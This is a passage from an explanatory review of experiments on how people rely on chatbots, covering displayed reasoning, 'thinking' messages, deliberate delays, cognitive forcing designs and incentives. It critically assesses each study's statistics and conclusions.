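Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it immediately with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it. The researchers found no significant differences between these groups and suggest that users care less about how reasoning is shown than about how reliable it is.

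The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Everyone saw all three endings and both kinds of reasoning, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across these conditions. But each participant saw only one display format, which left about 23 people per group. Average trust was 3.92 when the reasoning appeared at once and 3.91 when it appeared after a delay, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to +0.4. The delay could therefore have raised or lowered trust by about as much as the 0.39 gap between certain and uncertain statements.

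Acceptance was 89 per cent with immediate reasoning and 95 per cent with delayed reasoning. The interval for that difference runs from about 2 points lower to 15 points higher with the delay.

An experiment with 23 people per group has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. If delayed reasoning had as large an effect as waiting had on thoughtfulness in Tan and colleagues' experiment, a study this size would miss it about four times in five. The researchers had calculated that 48 people were enough to detect a medium effect. That is plausible for comparisons within the same people, but comparing three separate groups with one score per person would require about 200 people in total.

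People in the group with the button had to press it to see the reasoning, which could have provided direct evidence of scrutiny, but Sun and colleagues don't report how often anyone did. They also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, although the experiment had no group without reasoning.

### Supportive and expert "thinking"

Some "thinking" messages describe the chatbot's intentions instead of its reasoning. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages with 234 people. Each participant told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them, and got a short suggestion for each. Before each suggestion, one group saw a supportive message for five seconds, another saw an expert one, and a third saw no message.

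A person who felt guilty about seeing too little of their parents saw an expert message about "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits. In supportive messages, the chatbot instead promised empathy and a safe environment. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the suggestions in all three groups, so the messages didn't reflect any difference in how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

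| Average rating | Supportive message | Expert message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, 0 to 100 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust, 0 to 100 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth, 1 to 7 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence, 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no message, supportive messages significantly raised perceived empathy and warmth, by about 0.4 standard deviations each. Expert messages significantly raised the score for understanding and trust. Perceived competence did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), although in their comments some participants who saw expert messages called the chatbot competent.

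The two groups that saw messages also waited five seconds longer than the third group, so the wait may have caused part of the difference. Participants mentioned both the wait and the messages. One said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", and another believed that its information came from sources it considered reliable. The message had encouraged that belief, but nothing in the experiment made the advice more reliable.

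A few people also used the pause to reflect. One said that it "allowed me to gather my thoughts", but added that it also helped them trust that the chatbot was taking its time to answer seriously. One participant expected a strategic, personal reply after reading the expert message and was disappointed by how basic the suggestion was, so at least one person did compare the advice with what the message had led them to expect. The researchers didn't measure whether people evaluated the advice more carefully or followed it.

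### Should designers slow chatbots down?

Some researchers want designers to use delays deliberately. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a slow response may be better when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to consider someone for parole. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) extends the idea to chatbots and calls it "positive friction", meaning pauses and other small obstacles that move users from intuitive to deliberate thinking. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites evidence that delays can make people reflect more before they post on social media. Enforced waiting is also a form of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer.

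A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI, and others had an ordinary chatbot. In two further groups, the chatbot began as a tutor that did not write text on request. Each person in the "contribution" group could get it to write text once they had stated a position and given an argument for it. Each person in the "timed" group had to wait as long as someone in the contribution group had taken, regardless of what they themselves had written. Of the 60 people in the timed group whose wait ended before they finished the essay, only 22 had written a position and an argument by the end of the wait, and 16 had written nothing.

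Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, half of them flawed, without help. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups and did not differ significantly, so neither kind of restriction clearly made people better at catching flaws. The contribution group finished judging in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 for the timed group and 22.2 for people who had used the ordinary chatbot. The comparison with the timed group is imperfect because the researchers recruited that group later and a software fault kept the feature from 14 of its 94 members.

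Obstacles can also direct effort to the wrong place. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six kinds of obstacle with 24 people. One blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made the work longer and more demanding, but their effects on how well people remembered the material varied. Chen and Gero conclude that extra effort doesn't help if people spend it managing the interface. They had already dropped designs with long waits because they thought the waits would feel punitive.

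The main objection to artificial delays is that they encourage users to trust an answer more than its quality justifies. Tan and colleagues call this "performative deliberation", and Tan told WSN that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is just by slowing it down. Users can't see how long the model needed, and they may not suspect an added delay because a pause looks like normal chatbot behaviour. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 young adults for *The Siren Song of LLMs* and found that they often missed or excused manipulative tactics that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour, such as flattery and long-winded replies.

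Even a genuine delay is a poor guide to an answer's quality. More reasoning can improve a model's answer to a given question, which is some reason to trust slower answers. But a model may also take longer because the question is hard, and it is more likely to get hard questions wrong. Users who trust slow answers more may therefore check the answers to hard questions less carefully.

Tan and colleagues recommend that designers who slow replies on purpose tell users about the delay or let them control the pace. They also suggest filling the pause with a question, such as what the user expects the answer to include. They didn't test this suggestion, but a user who responds to the question has something to compare with the AI's answer.

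## Rewards, feedback and required first answers

By default, people check chatbots' answers only some of the time. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study seldom opened sources, and most participants in Pang and colleagues' study seldom read a model's reasoning in their own work. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when an answer is wrong and a minute's thought would reveal the error, which the earlier findings don't show. They also tested whether a deadline, money or feedback makes a difference.

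### An optional chatbot that was often wrong

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer like the 5 in the lily pond puzzle. Most participants had a chatbot next to each problem and could use it as much or as little as they liked. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give, at random, the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

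In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could did so on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. Both of these figures include problems on which they did not consult it.

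The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that many people would have given anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Participants consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42 per cent of the problems it got wrong, yet their accuracy on those problems was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone. If participants did as well when they ignored the chatbot as they would have done alone, only about a third of the wrong answers they took from it replaced a right one. In the other cases, the chatbot probably confirmed a mistake they were about to make. Schemmer and colleagues' narrower definition of over-reliance would exclude those cases, even though participants still failed to check the chatbot's answer.

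Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that persists when the advice is wrong and researchers reward accuracy.

### How much reasoning the chatbot displayed

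Participants saw very little reasoning. GPT-4o does not write a separate reasoning trace before answering, and Shaw and Nave say its answers came with "a short explanatory rationale". The hidden instructions had already fixed the answer, so the rationale was a post-hoc explanation.

Everyone who consulted the chatbot got a rationale, so the experiments can't show whether the rationale made people more or less likely to follow a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave suggest that "transparent explanations" might encourage people to think, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether humanlike cues cause people to defer, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The results do show that a short explanation was not enough to make most people catch an error they could have found with simple arithmetic.

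### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Everyone tried one problem without the chatbot, and the time limit cut accuracy on it from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell with the limit from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. So people with the time limit and a correct chatbot did much better than people working alone without the limit.

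The deadline did not make people follow wrong answers more often (72.3 per cent with the deadline, 74.6 per cent without it). But people who rejected a wrong answer under time pressure were less likely to find the right one.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned after each problem whether they had been right. The table compares them with the other participants and with those in the first experiment. The first three columns of figures show accuracy, and the next two show how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are calculated from those two rates.

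| | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

With payment and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often and accepted right ones slightly more often. Sensitivity rose from 0.31 to 1.22, a larger difference than any display of reasoning produced in the experiments on exam problems. The most likely explanation is that people worked out more of the problems. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers too.

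However, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving problems alone, so wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy considerably. Without payment and feedback, people were about 12 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. With payment and feedback, the gap was about 19 points. The figures for working alone come from only one problem per person, so the apparent increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

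Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. The two are very different remedies. A company could hardly pay its customers to check a chatbot's answers, though customers often already have a stake in whether the answers are right. Feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and people often ask a chatbot because nobody around them does.

### Surrender or sensible deference?

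Shaw and Nave observed what they call *cognitive surrender*, which is adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people give a tool a limited task, such as arithmetic on a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same contrast to explain why students who do mathematics with generative AI retain less, although calculators and spreadsheets had no such effect. Students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can do that for them as well as the arithmetic.

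They also propose that AI is now a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation. According to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think it influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments don't show that a third system is needed, because they included no human adviser for comparison, and people might follow a confident one in the same way.

To estimate how common surrender was, Shaw and Nave took the cases in all three experiments in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted 73.2 per cent as surrender because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7 per cent as offloading because the person rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. These labels depend only on the final answer, so someone who deliberated over the lily pond puzzle for two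 minutes and still settled on 5 would count as having surrendered. The count also leaves out people who copied a right answer without reading the rationale.

Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be "adaptive or even optimal". Participants had no reason to expect ChatGPT to get half of these puzzles wrong, since a current model would solve nearly all of them. At the rates in the first experiment, a chatbot would improve people's accuracy if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. If it was right 95 per cent of the time, people would solve about 69 per cent of the problems.

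Participants also had little financial incentive to check the chatbot's answers. In the first two experiments they earned nothing extra for a right answer, so on the cost-benefit account they had little reason to make an effort. In the third, if half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a check would have revealed 64 per cent of the mistakes, and each mistake cost 20 cents, then a check was worth about 6.4 cents plus a small chance in the lottery. To someone who values their time at $12 an hour, 6.4 cents is worth about 19 seconds.

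*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) asks whether people delegate appropriately or defer beyond what a system has shown it can do. Participants who got feedback saw evidence that this chatbot was unreliable and became more selective, so they had not truly given up their judgement. They still followed 58 per cent of its wrong answers, but some of those came before they had seen it fail, and seven problems gave them little time to learn. The results clearly show that people don't check much when they have no particular reason to, but are weaker evidence that people lose the ability to judge for themselves.

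### The first cognitive forcing designs for AI

If people check little by default, a designer can try to make them check more. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty diagnoses, and medical researchers call these methods cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general view of how competent it is.

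The analysis included data from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

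Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a figure for the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- Explanation on request: participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation.
- Own answer first: participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- Enforced wait: participants saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

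Each person tried two designs, and some did part of the task without AI. The table covers only the questions the AI got wrong. In the last two columns, people count as right only if both of their choices were right, and as following the AI only if both choices followed it.

| | Right ingredient removed | Followed AI on removal | Both choices right | Followed AI on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 18% | – |
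| Explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 3% | 30% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 9% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove (p = 0.003). Over-reliance across both choices together fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Even with forcing, people chose the right ingredient to remove far less often than people who had no AI to mislead them.

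Forcing did not improve performance overall. People removed the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that they accepted about 67 per cent of its correct choices with forcing and 72 per cent without. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, and a criterion of about −0.2 with forcing and −0.5 without. These figures are rough, but they suggest that people became warier of the AI in general and somewhat better at spotting its mistakes.

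Buçinca and colleagues report combined figures for the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore does not show how much it helps people to give their own answer first, or whether the wait had any effect.

### The cost in ratings, and who benefits

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Trust was slightly lower (3.72 against 3.91), and so was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. People did not find the task any harder.

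Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, when the AI is wrong, people perform best with the designs they like and trust least. Their evidence is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. Someone who distrusts an AI will follow it less whatever the design, so these correlations don't prove that a design must be unpleasant to be effective.

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people in the high half who got both choices right from 2 to 11 per cent. In the low half it rose from 3 to about 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing may mostly help people who already do well.

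The gap is less clear for choosing which ingredient to remove, where accuracy rose from 8 to 29 per cent in the high half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low half. People who enjoy thinking still over-relied on the AI. When explanations were shown at once, the high half followed the AI's wrong choice 77 per cent of the time and the low half 50 per cent, partly because the low half more often made mistakes of their own. The high half were also the ones who disliked forcing, giving it significantly lower ratings for trust and preference.

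In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a wrong chatbot did less harm to people with a higher need for cognition, but the association was modest. Trust in AI was a much stronger predictor. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

### Questions about an AI's writing plan

Buçinca and colleagues' participants judged short suggestions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing with longer text that is closer to visible reasoning. They had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

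Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then pressed a button to continue. A second group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it, and a third had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A fourth group did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

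People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered a failed step missed the most. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither differed significantly from the group that only pressed a button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their results support the weaker claim that it led to fewer missed errors than the other exercise, which may have distracted people.

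An additional analysis in the appendix contradicts the main text. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, 33 per cent against 52 per cent with no exercise, while the main text gives that group the highest. It also reverses the main finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The analysis would then support the assumptions exercise, but it is not safe to rely on.

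The exercises did not significantly increase overall workload. People rated the two together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of errors they missed.

Interviews with another 12 people show how such questions might work. Five of them had gone straight to the draft and paid little attention to the plan. The questions sent people back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked to name an assumption, this person returned to the plan, which had been on the screen all along, and saw that the AI appeared to rely on information the task had not supplied.

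### Early and late access to a chatbot

Designers can also withhold the AI at first so that people start on their own. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. In the scenario, a company that had contaminated the water supply was offering a settlement, and participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to accept it, using seven documents of varying quality. Participants could use a chatbot with access to the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

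Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
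| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People wrote better essays with the chatbot from the start when they had 10 minutes, but those who started alone did better when they had 30. There is strong evidence that the time available changed the effect of access (p < 0.001), but no two groups with 30 minutes differed significantly in their essay scores. Pooling these groups by whether they had the chatbot from the start or began alone gives a difference of about 1.2 points, or 2.8 standard errors. That is fairly convincing, unless the researchers chose the grouping after seeing the results.

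People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes. They added hardly any arguments of their own (valid ones missing from the chatbot's replies), while people who started alone added about two. This count is a little unfair to the first group, because it leaves out arguments they thought of themselves if the chatbot also mentioned them. But their total scores also rose less. In the university's account of the study, Fu says this group went back to the documents less while writing.

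Late access to the chatbot made essays more balanced, but they did not score higher than essays by people who never had it. Among people given 30 minutes, the gap between the number of arguments for and against the settlement was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without the chatbot, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. One participant wrote the essay, then asked the chatbot for pros and cons. Of the people with late access and 30 minutes, 31 per cent said they used it mainly for reassurance.

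The study measured how well people reasoned about documents, not whether they caught an AI's mistakes. The researchers planted no errors and found none in their own tests of the chatbot.

### When people answer first and still follow the AI

Forcing directly affects what users do, whereas they can ignore visible reasoning. For instance, a two-sided explanation gives them an objection but doesn't make them consider it. Forcing therefore has an advantage when people could find a mistake but don't look for one, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

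Requiring a first answer does not reliably prevent people from relying too much on the AI, though. Participants in the hiring task had to answer first and still followed the AI too often. Participants in the hotel-review experiment also had to answer first, but they changed some right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Scores were also low on the law school questions, even though a button hid the AI's choice.

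Answering first lets people see when they disagree with the AI, but not who is right. A manager with a private score for personality fit has good reason to keep their answer, while someone who guessed at an integral may sensibly switch. To settle the disagreement, they need something they can check, such as a line of working or a source. Forcing and visible reasoning might therefore work best together, with the interface directing users to a particular step, as the questions about writing plans did. This is still a guess, because none of the experiments in this section compared forcing with and without visible reasoning.

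Forcing can also make results worse when the AI is usually right. At the rates implied by Buçinca and colleagues' averages, it improves the choice of ingredient to remove only if the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, forcing would lower accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent. It is especially hard to justify for someone in a hurry. With only 10 minutes to write, the people who had to wait for the chatbot produced the worst essays of all.
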